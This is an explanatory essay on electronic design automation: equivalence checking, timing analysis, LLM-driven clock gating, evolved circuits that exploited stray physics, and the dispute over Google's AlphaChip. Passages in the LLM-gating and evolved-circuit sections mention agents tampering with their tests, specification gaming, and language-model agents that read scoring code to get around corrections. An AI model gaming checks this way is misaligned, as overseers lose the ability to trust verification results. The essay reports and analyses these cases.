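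The conflict comes partly from comparing different circuits. Intel synthesized control logic, which is irregular and tedious to design, but kept drawing the datapaths of the 486 and the first Pentium by hand. Datapaths repeat the same pattern for every bit, and human designers also beat placement programs on such circuits. Synthesis succeeded because it was about as good as a person on much of the logic and far faster, and because designers could check what it produced.

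### Equivalence checking on a two-gate circuit

Sun's engineers took weeks to check one circuit. Equivalence checking automates that work.

Suppose a circuit has two inputs, a and b. An AND gate combines them into a signal p. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, then combines a with p. The synthesis program replaces both gates with an inverter and an AND gate that compute "a and not b." This is smaller, because an XOR gate needs more transistors than an inverter. The checker has to determine whether the two circuits ever produce different outputs for the same inputs.

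1. It matches the inputs and outputs of the two circuits. *EquivFusion* (2026), which describes one such checker, pairs them by name and stops with an error if their number or types differ.
2. It connects both circuits to the same a and b.
3. It joins the two outputs with a further XOR gate, whose output d is 1 exactly when the circuits disagree. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping*, describe the general case, in which every pair of outputs gets an XOR gate and an OR gate combines the results. Engineers call the joined circuit a miter.
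4. It asks a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, to find an input that makes d equal 1.

| a | b | p | Original output | Optimized output | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two inputs, the checker could try all four rows. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 inputs, and trying every combination at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. The solver can instead rule out several combinations at once. It sets d to 1 and tries a = 0. Then p is 0 and both outputs are 0 whatever b is, which contradicts d = 1 and rules out two rows. If a = 1, p equals b and both outputs are the opposite of b, which also contradicts d = 1. Both values of a fail, so the circuits are equivalent.

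If the synthesis program had left out the inverter, the solver could have returned a = 1, b = 0. The original outputs 1 for that input and the faulty version outputs 0.

*ReVEAL* (2025) describes a common shortcut for checking that two large circuits are equivalent. The checker simulates both circuits on sample inputs to find internal signals that always seem to agree. It then proves these pairs equal one by one, starting near the inputs, and merges each pair so that later proofs are shorter. According to Zhu and colleagues, this can fail because heavy optimization leaves few matching signals, and because arithmetic circuits contain long chains of XOR gates, about which a solver can deduce little until it has fixed almost every input.

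Circuits with memory need a stronger check. The warning-light counter could detect a count of ten from all four bits or from only two. A basic check assumes the stored bits can take any value, so it would report that the two versions differ at a count of 11, which never occurs. A sequential check, such as the one in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026), also uses the starting state and the rule for each next state, so it can show that the counter never reaches 11.

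### Why a checker can be simpler than the optimizer

A synthesis program chooses among an enormous number of correct netlists while trading area against delay. Early versions of the Synopsys program did this with rules that designers suggested, each replacing one arrangement of gates with a better one. De Geus recalls that adding rules helped for a while and then made the results worse, because the rules interfered with one another.

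The checker has none of these problems. It needs no objective function, and its result does not depend on how the optimizer produced the netlist or whether a better one exists. Developers can therefore rewrite the optimizer completely, and engineers can keep using the same check.

A modern SAT solver used to compare two circuits is a complicated program that could contain mistakes. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes solvers whose answers another program can check. If the circuits differ, the solver gives an input that shows the difference, and anyone can simulate it. If they don't, the solver writes out a step-by-step proof, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones, which requires no searching. Engineers then need to trust only that small program and the translation of the circuits into a formula.

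All this relies on RTL and netlists having exact meanings in Boolean logic, which most things people might want to optimize lack. Even for netlists, the checking covers only correctness, and no comparable check can confirm that a large netlist is as small as possible.

### Timing, design rules and layout

A netlist can be logically correct and still too slow. Timing analysis calculates the latest time each signal can arrive. If the inputs of an AND gate arrive 2.0 and 3.5 nanoseconds after the clock tick, and the gate takes 0.5 nanoseconds, its output is ready at 4.0. The program works forward through the circuit this way, then backward from the deadline to find when each signal is needed. A signal's slack is the time it is needed minus the time it arrives, and negative slack means that the circuit may fail at that clock speed.

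IBM developed this method for its 3081 mainframe to avoid following every path separately. A chain of 30 stages with two routes through each has over a billion paths, but the program visits each gate only once in each direction. It also ignores signal values, so it may err on the safe side by rejecting a circuit for a slow path that no input ever uses. Wrong delay estimates are more dangerous, and before layout nobody knows how long the wires will be, so engineers repeat the analysis after layout. In Design & Reuse's *De Geus IDs trouble spots for system-on-a-chip designs*, de Geus mentions a Sun designer who went back and forth between logic and layout 23 times to get the timing right.

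Signoff checks the widths and spacing of the drawn shapes against the design rules, and it also checks that the layout matches the netlist. For the second check, a program works out from the shapes where the transistors are and which wires touch, rebuilds a netlist, and compares it with the intended one. Intel used an in-house program to check the connections of its 386 processor in the mid-1980s.

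### What the checks cannot establish

Equivalence checking confirms that the netlist matches the RTL, and the layout comparison confirms that the shapes match the netlist. Neither check shows that the RTL is right. For the Pentium, Intel's engineers formally compared their hand-drawn datapath circuits with the RTL, but the chip still became notorious for a division error that made some results very slightly wrong. Comparing circuits with the RTL cannot show that the RTL itself divides correctly. After the error, Intel began working with academic researchers on proofs of the arithmetic. Gelsinger and colleagues report that simulation remained the main way to find functional mistakes and used more than 80% of the computing resources.

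The checks also cover only qualities that someone wrote down. The IBM diagrams that the designer called unreadable were logically correct. Synthesis programs could be unstable. A trivial change to the RTL could produce a completely different netlist, wasting the work engineers had put into tuning the old one, even though both netlists would have passed the checks. IBM eventually added a mode that reads the previous design and protects the parts that have not changed.

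Security can suffer in the same way. Attackers can sometimes recover an encryption key by measuring small variations in a chip's power use. Two netlists may compute the same function but leak different amounts of information about the key, and neither equivalence checking nor timing analysis would detect the difference.

### The same gate on a language model

Synthesis programs mostly make replacements that their developers designed to be safe, but a language model can write any code, including code that breaks the circuit. In *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating*, Chang, Kim and Shin (2027) used equivalence checking to make Claude Sonnet 5.5's edits safe to accept. They did the work in 2026.

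Clock gating saves power by stopping the clock to a register in cycles when its value doesn't need to change. The engineer normally has to find a condition that identifies those cycles and write it into the RTL. In the study, the model first wrote three test workloads for each design (idle, typical and peak), and the user chose one as the target. Four agents then worked in turn, each with instructions for one gating technique and a list of the registers with the most wasted clock activity. The agents could read and edit the RTL and look up how often a register changed.

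An edit had to pass four conditions:

- a sequential equivalence check against the original RTL succeeds;
- power under the chosen workload is lower than in the last accepted version;
- the circuit meets its timing target after synthesis;
- its area is at most 10% larger than the original's.

After a rejection, the agent received the error messages or measurements and tried again. If it failed ten times, the system discarded its changes.

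The specialized agents cut power by 23.6% on average across five designs and three workloads, compared with 4.1% for a commercial tool and 8.6% for a single agent without the instructions. Area grew by at most 2.9%. For example, the single agent concluded that a processor's cycle counter could not be gated because it changes every cycle, but the specialized agents split the counter in two and stopped the clock to the upper bits, which change much less often.

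The gate rejected edits that the checker failed to prove equivalent, including some from the commercial tool, as well as edits that it proved different. This strictness was useful, but runs took up to 84 minutes, most of which went into equivalence checking and synthesis.

The gate also had gaps. It tested timing before clock-tree synthesis added the clock wiring, and one accepted design then missed its timing target by 4 trillionths of a second. Timing analysis at signoff would catch this. The choice of workload is harder to check. A memory-card controller that the agents had optimized for idling saved 15.7% of its power when idle but only 2.8% at peak load. No accepted design used more power under the other workloads, so the choice did little harm here, but a person still had to make it. Two of the five designs were encryption circuits, and none of the four conditions tested whether their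 power use could reveal secrets.

### Who decides what in synthesis

A synthesis program searches over netlists, which is riskier than searching over placements because most netlists don't compute the intended function. Developers therefore restrict the program to replacements that should preserve the function, and the equivalence check catches the ones that don't.

The engineer sets the clock period and other limits, and the tool's developers decide how the program trades area against delay within them. At IBM, when a chip came out slightly too slow, designers adjusted the arrival times they had specified and ran LSS again. The program could not adjust those times itself. If the clock period cannot be met, a synthesis tool returns a circuit with negative slack and reports the failure.

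While it runs, the program changes its own copy of the circuit and writes out a netlist and reports. Later versions of IBM's system could replace a gate, recalculate the timing and undo the change if it hadn't helped. This kind of trial and error is selection in Demski's sense. The program normally keeps no data from earlier runs. IBM's mode for protecting unchanged logic reads the previous netlist, but as an input file.

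Equivalence checking, timing analysis, the later layout steps and the designer can all reject the result of logic synthesis. The clock-gating agents faced similar checks, but they had far more freedom in what they could write and revised their next attempt after each rejection. They weren't limited to a list of safe replacements, so only the equivalence check kept the circuit's function intact. It was therefore important that their tools let them edit the design but not the check, since some agents with wider access have tampered with their tests.

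## Evolved circuits that used physics their designers had not considered

Placement and synthesis programs work on a description of a circuit. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex built search programs that worked on hardware instead. These programs loaded each candidate circuit onto a real device and scored it by measuring what the device did. Some of the resulting circuits relied on effects that nobody had planned for, including radio waves in the room. Writers on AI safety now cite these circuits as examples of optimizers getting around their limits.

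### Thompson's tone discriminator

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes the first such experiment on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbors. A string of 1,800 bits set what the 100 cells did and how they connected. No string could damage the chip, so the program could try any of them.

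The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock or a capacitor to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, so the cells had to distinguish periods roughly 100,000 times longer than their own delays, which many people thought was impossible.

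Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, combines and randomly alters candidates:

1. It started with 50 random strings.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip and played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency. An analog circuit added up the output voltage during each tone.
3. It scored the circuit by how much the output differed between the two frequencies.
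4. It copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes each.

The scoring rule was:

score = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit that copies its input is high half the time at both frequencies, so the difference should be zero. In practice, the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, and without correction the search got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ to cancel the equipment's bias. An earlier rule, which only checked whether the output counted as high or low, had failed because it did not reward small improvements.

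The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 2,550, the best circuit produced waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer." The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The run lasted two to three weeks, almost all of it spent playing tones to the circuits.

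Digital designers treat a logic gate as either on or off, but a gate is a small group of transistors whose output can pass through every voltage in between. The scoring rule did not require the gates to behave digitally inside the circuit. Later analysis suggested that the circuit kept time through a subtle analog property, possibly stray capacitance, that made its internal delays vary with the input frequency.

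### Unconnected cells, temperature and location

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. A program then picked cells at random, held their outputs constant, and kept each change that did not lower the score. Because some effects were too small for the program to detect, he finished by hand, watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

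Only 32 cells affected the circuit's performance, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them at a constant value badly damaged performance, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the roughly 10°C range the chip had experienced during the run. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the two tones.

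Retellings often describe the circuit as more fragile than this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that the circuit worked only in the laboratory's temperature conditions and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson suggested that it might exploit such peculiarities, but he did not try another chip in the 1996 experiment. He loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, while another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit therefore depended somewhat on its exact patch of silicon, but a short further search was enough to adapt it.

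### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor and a resistor. Layzell's equipment provided ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them, but no capacitors.

In preliminary trials that rewarded only oscillation, the search had no partial successes to improve, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. Layzell therefore gave credit for any output, even noise. The score was the strength of the output plus a bonus that grew as the frequency got closer to 25 kHz and steadier over 20 samples, which covered only 2 milliseconds.

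In 10 of 20 runs, the search produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but, on an oscilloscope, showed only a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which happened to be steady enough over 2 milliseconds for the circuits to score well. The circuit board's metal tracks served as an aerial, connected through an open switch with a very high resistance. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate were so sensitive that a hand held near them raised their output voltage.

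This is an early case of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The experimenters gave no frequency bonus at or below 60 Hz, so that the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply could not be mistaken for oscillation, but they had not considered signals from the computers in the room.

Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current was flowing to ground through it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Loading the same circuit again restored the oscillation, with the iron on or off, but only if the program set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell thought the circuit needed some initial electric charge that only this sequence left behind.

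### Scoring on hardware and in a simulator

The genetic algorithm needed no information about radio to find these circuits. When a random change left a switch open with a length of metal track attached, the output grew a little and the score rose. The program then copied that string more often, and later changes strengthened the effect. Anything in the room that changed the output voltage could affect the score, even if no one had considered it part of the experiment.

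A simulated circuit can respond only to what the programmers included, so it picks up no radio waves unless someone has written them into the model. Bird and Layzell conclude for this reason that it is practically impossible to evolve a new kind of sensor in simulation. Their physical oscillators were also hard to reproduce. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected did not oscillate, and replacing the physical transistors with nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by up to 30%.

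Simulators have errors that a search can exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behavior, retells an experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber in which a program learned to play the video game *Doom* inside a neural network's imitation of it. The program found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in the imitation but not in the real game.

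A circuit that relies on a simulator's mistake may never work on any hardware, and a single physical test can expose it. A circuit that relies on conditions in its laboratory works there but may fail elsewhere, so exposing it takes tests under different conditions. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's quirks would then score badly on the others. He did not think this was certain to work, since no set of tests can cover every combination of conditions.

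### Inverse design of radio chips

Radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals, use metal structures whose shape determines how the structures handle each frequency. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions. Inverse design starts from the desired behavior and searches a much larger range of shapes, often by treating the metal layer as a grid of pixels that are filled or empty.

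Simulating the electromagnetic fields of every candidate would take too long, so in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton used a neural network to predict how much of a signal a flat metal pattern would transmit or reflect. Using these predictions, the search produced an irregular pattern for the output of a power amplifier. The amplifier works from 30 to 94 GHz, and its maximum output varies from about 47 to 89 milliwatts across that range. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) extends the method to whole circuits. Reinforcement learning selects the arrangement of components and their values, and inverse design then produces the metal structures between them.

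Toohey (2026) compares the layouts to QR codes in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta said of the structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." People lack an explanation of why a particular shape works, but they can still simulate what it does at each frequency. They can also build it and measure it, as the Princeton group did with its chips.

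The full simulation matters because the emulator can be wrong. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) shows a layout in which adding one metal pixel substantially changes the transmitted signal. A neural network trained on other layouts may miss such a sharp change, and an optimizer that relies on the network can settle on a structure that fails in full simulation. The paper's system runs the full simulator during the search. It generates several layouts at once, simulates them, estimates how differences in shape correlate with differences in behavior, and moves all the layouts toward the target. It then simulates the final candidates again before selecting one.

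*Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) reports designs whose predicted behavior was close to the target, and describes two filters built to validate the method. One replaces a conventional filter whose gaps were too narrow for the factory's rules. This kind of design does not require neural networks. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a guided random search that needs no training data and produces designs with several metal layers, whereas the earlier Princeton work used one.

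The projects that built their designs tested them physically only after the search, so, unlike in the Sussex experiments, thousands of small changes could not accumulate to suit one laboratory. Physical testing is still weaker than equivalence checking, which covers every possible input to a digital circuit, because engineers can measure only some frequencies, temperatures and copies of the chip.

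### Whether the search was an agent

Bird and Layzell call the evolved radio "epistemically autonomous," meaning that the experimenters had not fixed which signals from the world it could use. The term accurately describes the radio's inputs, but it doesn't show that the radio had a goal. The finished circuits did not adapt when conditions changed. When someone unplugged the soldering iron, the oscillator stopped and did not restart until someone reloaded the circuit.

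The genetic algorithm did adapt, recovering full performance in 100 generations after Thompson moved the population to a new corner of the chip. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, the search process is therefore more plausibly an agent than the circuit, and they make a similar point about training and a trained program. But the algorithm stored only 50 strings and their scores. It had no representation of radio waves or computers, and it selected parents by their current scores without predicting where a change might lead. It had no step that could have kept the computers running, so if someone had switched them off, the radio circuits' scores would have fallen and other circuits would have replaced them.

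Dharna and colleagues go further, arguing from their collection that ordinary constraints become less reliable as optimizers become more capable, and that a system will go outside its intended limits if it can reach its goal that way. The evolved radio is poor evidence for either point. Half of Layzell's runs ended in a real oscillator, even though the radio signals were in the room throughout. The search was also weak by the standards of chip design. Thompson's run made about 250,000 evaluations in a space of some 10<sup>542</sup> possible strings.

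These weak searches nevertheless exploited more physics than any placement program because of how they were scored. Thompson's search could output only a string of 1,800 bits, which is as limited as a placement program's list of coordinates. But its score depended on everything those bits caused on the chip, whereas a placement program calculates wirelength from the coordinates alone. Keeping an optimizer within known limits therefore requires restricting what can affect its score as well as what it can propose.

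An optimizer without goals can still be dangerous if people rely on its results. The circuits that needed the oscilloscope worked while they were being measured and failed once it was disconnected. This happened because the search had only scored them with the oscilloscope connected. They had no intention to deceive, although the same behavior in a person would seem deceptive. Nobody had given the radio circuit an aerial, so a list of its official inputs would have missed the one it used.

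Such failures are easier to correct than failures that a system works to preserve. The researchers discovered the radio by looking at the oscilloscope, and a better scoring rule would have removed its advantage. The algorithm had no way to resist that change. Language-model agents that take shortcuts can be harder to contain, since they may be able to read the scoring code and look for a way around a correction.

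## Learned floorplanning: AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Macro placement was one of the last layout tasks where an expert working by hand could often beat a program. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google (2020) reported that their program matched or beat the experts and, unlike earlier placers, improved with practice. *Nature* published a revised account, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), and Google named the program AlphaChip in 2024.

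AlphaChip is trained with reinforcement learning, so its developers call it an agent. Several generations of Google's chips have used its layouts, but other researchers dispute that it is better than older methods.

### How AlphaChip places a block

Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks, and AlphaChip places the macros of one block at a time. It was built for the blocks of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips for running AI. Each block has up to a few hundred macros and millions of small cells. A commercial tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one floorplan, and reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of scored examples, so AlphaChip has to learn from a proxy score that is quick to compute.

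1. The program groups the small cells into a few thousand clusters. It treats the netlist as a graph whose nodes are the macros and clusters, with edges between nodes that are closely connected.
2. A neural network turns this graph into lists of numbers. Each edge combines the numbers of the two nodes it joins, and each node then averages its edges. After several rounds, a node's numbers also reflect more distant parts of the circuit.
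3. The program takes the largest macro first. A second network gives a probability for every square of a grid laid over the block. The program rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, then picks one of the rest at random according to the probabilities.
4. It repeats this for each macro, and the reward is zero every time.
5. After the last macro, a conventional method based on springs places the clusters of small cells, and the program calculates the reward for the whole layout.
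6. The training algorithm adjusts the networks so that choices that led to better scores than expected become more likely. The program then clears the block and starts again.

The reward in the *Nature* paper is:

R = −(wirelength) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density)

Wirelength is the half-perimeter measure that older placers use, scaled for the circuit. Congestion is the average over the most crowded 10% of the grid, estimated from a rough trial routing. Mirhoseini and colleagues set both weights, λ and γ, to 0.01. The 2020 version had no density term and only enforced a density limit. Neither version calculates timing or power, which Mirhoseini and colleagues expected to improve as the wires got shorter.

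The weights can decide which layout wins. Suppose a small block has three possible layouts with these made-up scores:

| Layout | Wirelength | Congestion | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything packed together | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Macros in a ring around the cells | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Everything spread out | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The reward for each layout then depends on the weights:

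| Weights | Packed | Ring | Spread | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01, γ = 0.01 | −0.417 | −0.474 | −0.560 | Packed |
| λ = 0.5, γ = 0.01 | −0.858 | −0.719 | −0.854 | Ring |
| λ = 0.5, γ = 0.5 | −1.250 | −1.160 | −1.050 | Spread |

When the weights on congestion and density are small, the score depends almost entirely on wirelength. With a higher congestion weight, the ring scores best, and with a higher density weight as well, the spread-out layout does. A perfect optimizer would return a different layout for each row, and nothing in the reward indicates which row matches what the engineers want.

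### Practice on earlier chips

Annealing and analytical placers start afresh with every circuit. AlphaChip keeps its network weights, so work on one block can help with the next.

Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained a network on 10,000 layouts of five blocks to predict the reward. They built the placement program around this network and pretrained the program on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours. For a new block, they fine-tuned the program by continuing to train it on that block alone for up to six hours. The pretrained program can also place a new block in under a second without fine-tuning, but less well. Layouts improved as the number of pretraining blocks increased from two to five to 20.

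On Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pretraining needed over 30 more hours of training to converge than a pretrained one. This result became important in the dispute because the first outside test omitted pretraining.

### The comparison with human experts

The *Nature* paper compares AlphaChip's layouts of five blocks from the previous TPU with human layouts that engineers had refined over several months. A commercial tool placed the small cells around both sets of macros and measured the results. The table lists the human figure first and AlphaChip's second, and lower is better throughout. The timing columns show how far signals missed their deadlines, on the worst path and summed over all late paths.

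| Block | Worst miss (ps) | Total miss (ns) | Wire (m) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 51.12 / 51.29 | 3.74 / 3.59 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170 | 62.92 / 59.11 | 3.56 / 3.13 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 20.74 / 20.80 | 1.42 / 1.38 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 29.16 / 28.50 | 2.17 / 2.21 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 37.99 / 36.59 | 3.23 / 3.28 |

The abstract describes AlphaChip's floorplans as "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. That is fair for the worst timing miss, wirelength and power, but AlphaChip's total timing miss was larger than the human layouts' on three of the five blocks. RePlAce, the analytical placer, produced unusable layouts for three blocks. In the 2020 paper, layouts made by simulated annealing had 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion on average than AlphaChip's. That comparison used only the proxy,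 so it does not show whether the annealed layouts would have made worse chips.

Google put AlphaChip layouts into products. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. Google also used seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor.

Goldie and colleagues also describe an internal blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by the human experts. It beat one commercial placer 13 to 4 with three ties, and another 15 to 1 with four ties. This is stronger evidence than the proxy scores, but Google has not released the blocks, and the commercial placers' licenses forbid publishing the details.

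### The challenge from Cheng, Kahng and Markov

Google released code for the method in January 2022. A group at the University of California San Diego tested it on public designs in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). Google had released some parts only as compiled files, so the group reconstructed what those parts did. Annealing and a commercial placer both did better than Google's code.

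Igor Markov, a placement researcher who had worked at Google, made a broader case against the *Nature* paper, first in *The False Dawn* (2023) and then in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). Markov's main objections concern the evidence:

- Five secret blocks are too few when timing results vary so much between runs, and nobody outside Google can repeat the tests.
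- The six hours per block leave out 48 hours of pretraining.
- Mirhoseini and colleagues ran RePlAce on clustered circuits, although its developers designed it for unclustered ones.
- They did not report how annealing's layouts performed as finished chips.

Markov also doubted the method itself. AlphaChip places macros one by one on a coarse grid, whereas annealing can later move any of them. On one public circuit, a layout restricted to such a grid had 60% more wire than RePlAce's layout.

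Markov relied on two outside evaluations, the San Diego study and an unpublished 2022 draft by Google researchers, which also found annealing better. Goldie and colleagues object that Markov did not disclose that he had co-written the draft, and that an internal Google committee found the draft's claims unsupported. They add that Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Their careers are tied to AlphaChip, and Kahng helped develop RePlAce, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

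In September 2023, *Nature* added an editor's note to the paper, warning that its performance claims had been questioned, and began a second review. Goldie and colleagues quote the editor's conclusion from April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting." In September 2024, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the AlphaChip team. Markov replied that the addendum addressed none of the major concerns. By then, the commentary that had introduced the paper in *Nature* had been retracted by its author.

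Markov's article also repeats allegations of fraud from a former Google researcher's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. According to a court declaration they cite, the researcher told a Google investigator that he had no evidence for his suspicion. *Nature*'s review ended in the paper's favor, but it did not establish how AlphaChip compares with other placers on designs that outsiders can test.

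### Google's objections and the second test

Goldie and colleagues argued that the San Diego group had not tested AlphaChip at all, because the group had not pretrained it. They compared this to evaluating the Go program AlphaGo when it had never seen a game. They also criticized the group's computing power, length of training and choice of chips.

The San Diego group ran new tests to answer these points and reported the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, updated 2025), which a journal accepted in December 2025.

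| Disputed point | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None | Google's released model, pretrained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Parallel jobs collecting examples (Google used 512) | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors (Google used 16) | 8 | 8, a setup that Google researchers had recommended |
| Training length | Stopped early, according to Google | Up to twice the suggested length, with repeat runs after failures |
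| Manufacturing process | 45 and 12 nanometers | 7 nanometers added |

The second test used three public designs, each in three manufacturing processes, for nine cases in total. Cheng and colleagues also improved their annealing program. It ran 80 searches in parallel and paused nine times to replace the weaker ones with copies of the best eight.

Annealing scored better on the proxy than the pretrained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and used less wire in seven. Total timing was closer, and AlphaChip did better in more than half of the cases. On the two larger designs, human layouts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six cases. Cheng and colleagues conclude that annealing and human designers remain superior. Their results support this for wirelength and compute use, but much less clearly for timing.

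AlphaChip used far more computing time than annealing or the commercial placer. For one design, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, it used 21,507 processor-hours, counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary ones. Annealing used 896, and the commercial placer used fewer than three.

Pretraining helped less than Google's results suggested. On Ariane, the pretrained model took about as long to reach a good layout as one trained from scratch. On an enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros, the pretrained model succeeded where training from scratch repeatedly failed. However, annealing still found a layout with 12% less wire.

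The second test also favored Google on one disputed point. Cheng and colleagues had found in 2023 that AlphaChip benefited from a rough placement made by the previous tool in the flow. Goldie and colleagues denied this, and the effect disappeared with the newer code.

The evidence still has gaps. The second test did not use DREAMPlace to place the small cells, although Google now recommends it, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to evaluate the original method. Google's TPU blocks are still private. When Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public benchmarks, Google provided none.

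Both sides could therefore be right about their own designs. AlphaChip may have beaten the layouts Google had for its TPU blocks while doing no better on public designs than well-tuned simulated annealing, a method from 1983. It is clearly a capable placer, and Google uses it in production. The public evidence does not show that it is superhuman or that it is a stronger optimizer than simulated annealing.

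### A better score and a better chip

Cheng and colleagues also tested how well the proxy score predicts the quality of the finished chip. They took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with good proxy scores and completed the design for each. The rank correlation with the proxy score was 0.40 for final wirelength and 0.05 for the worst timing miss. Of two of these layouts picked at random, the one with the better proxy score has less wire about 70% of the time, but better worst-case timing only about 53% of the time.

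Goldie and colleagues had already responded to a similar finding from the first test. They noted that proxies in machine learning often correlate weakly with the real objective, and that Cheng and colleagues had excluded layouts with bad scores. Excluding those layouts lowers the correlation, since a proxy can separate bad layouts from good ones even if it ranks the good ones poorly. But late in its run, an optimizer chooses among good layouts, so improving the proxy score further may not make the chip faster.

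The choice of weights can also change which of two real layouts scores better. On Google's public version of Ariane, the commercial placer's layout used less wire than AlphaChip's but had higher congestion and density. Cheng and colleagues gave congestion and density a weight of 0.5 each, and AlphaChip's layout had the lower cost, at 0.761 against 0.946. With the *Nature* paper's weights of 0.01 applied to the same measurements, the commercial layout has the lower cost, at 0.092 against 0.105.

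### Macro placement in 2026

Many researchers have tried to improve on AlphaChip's learning method. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists programs that combine reinforcement learning with tree search, and others that refine an existing layout with a reward for regularity. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) tries to replace the hand-written reward with one learned from experts' layouts, because wirelength doesn't measure other aspects of quality, such as power delivery.

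A different approach uses a language model that can also interpret images. Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026), in *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer*, gave such a model written rules of good floorplanning. The rules include lining macros up, pushing them against the edges, leaving room near the block's connections and turning each macro so its pins face the right way. The system needs no training on each design, and an engineer can edit the rules.

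Ghose and colleagues compared it with a human layout, two commercial tools and an open-source placer, Hier-RTLMP. Their results for the human layout and the first commercial tool match those in the second San Diego test, so AlphaChip's results from that test can go in the same table. All the slack values are negative, so those closer to zero are better.

| Method | Ariane: wire (m) | Ariane: worst slack (ps) | BlackParrot: wire (m) | BlackParrot: worst slack (ps) |
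|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.68 | −88 | 25.9 | −97 |
| Commercial tool 1 | 4.06 | −154 | 23.1 | −144 |
| Commercial tool 2 | 3.99 | −144 | 24.1 | −182 |
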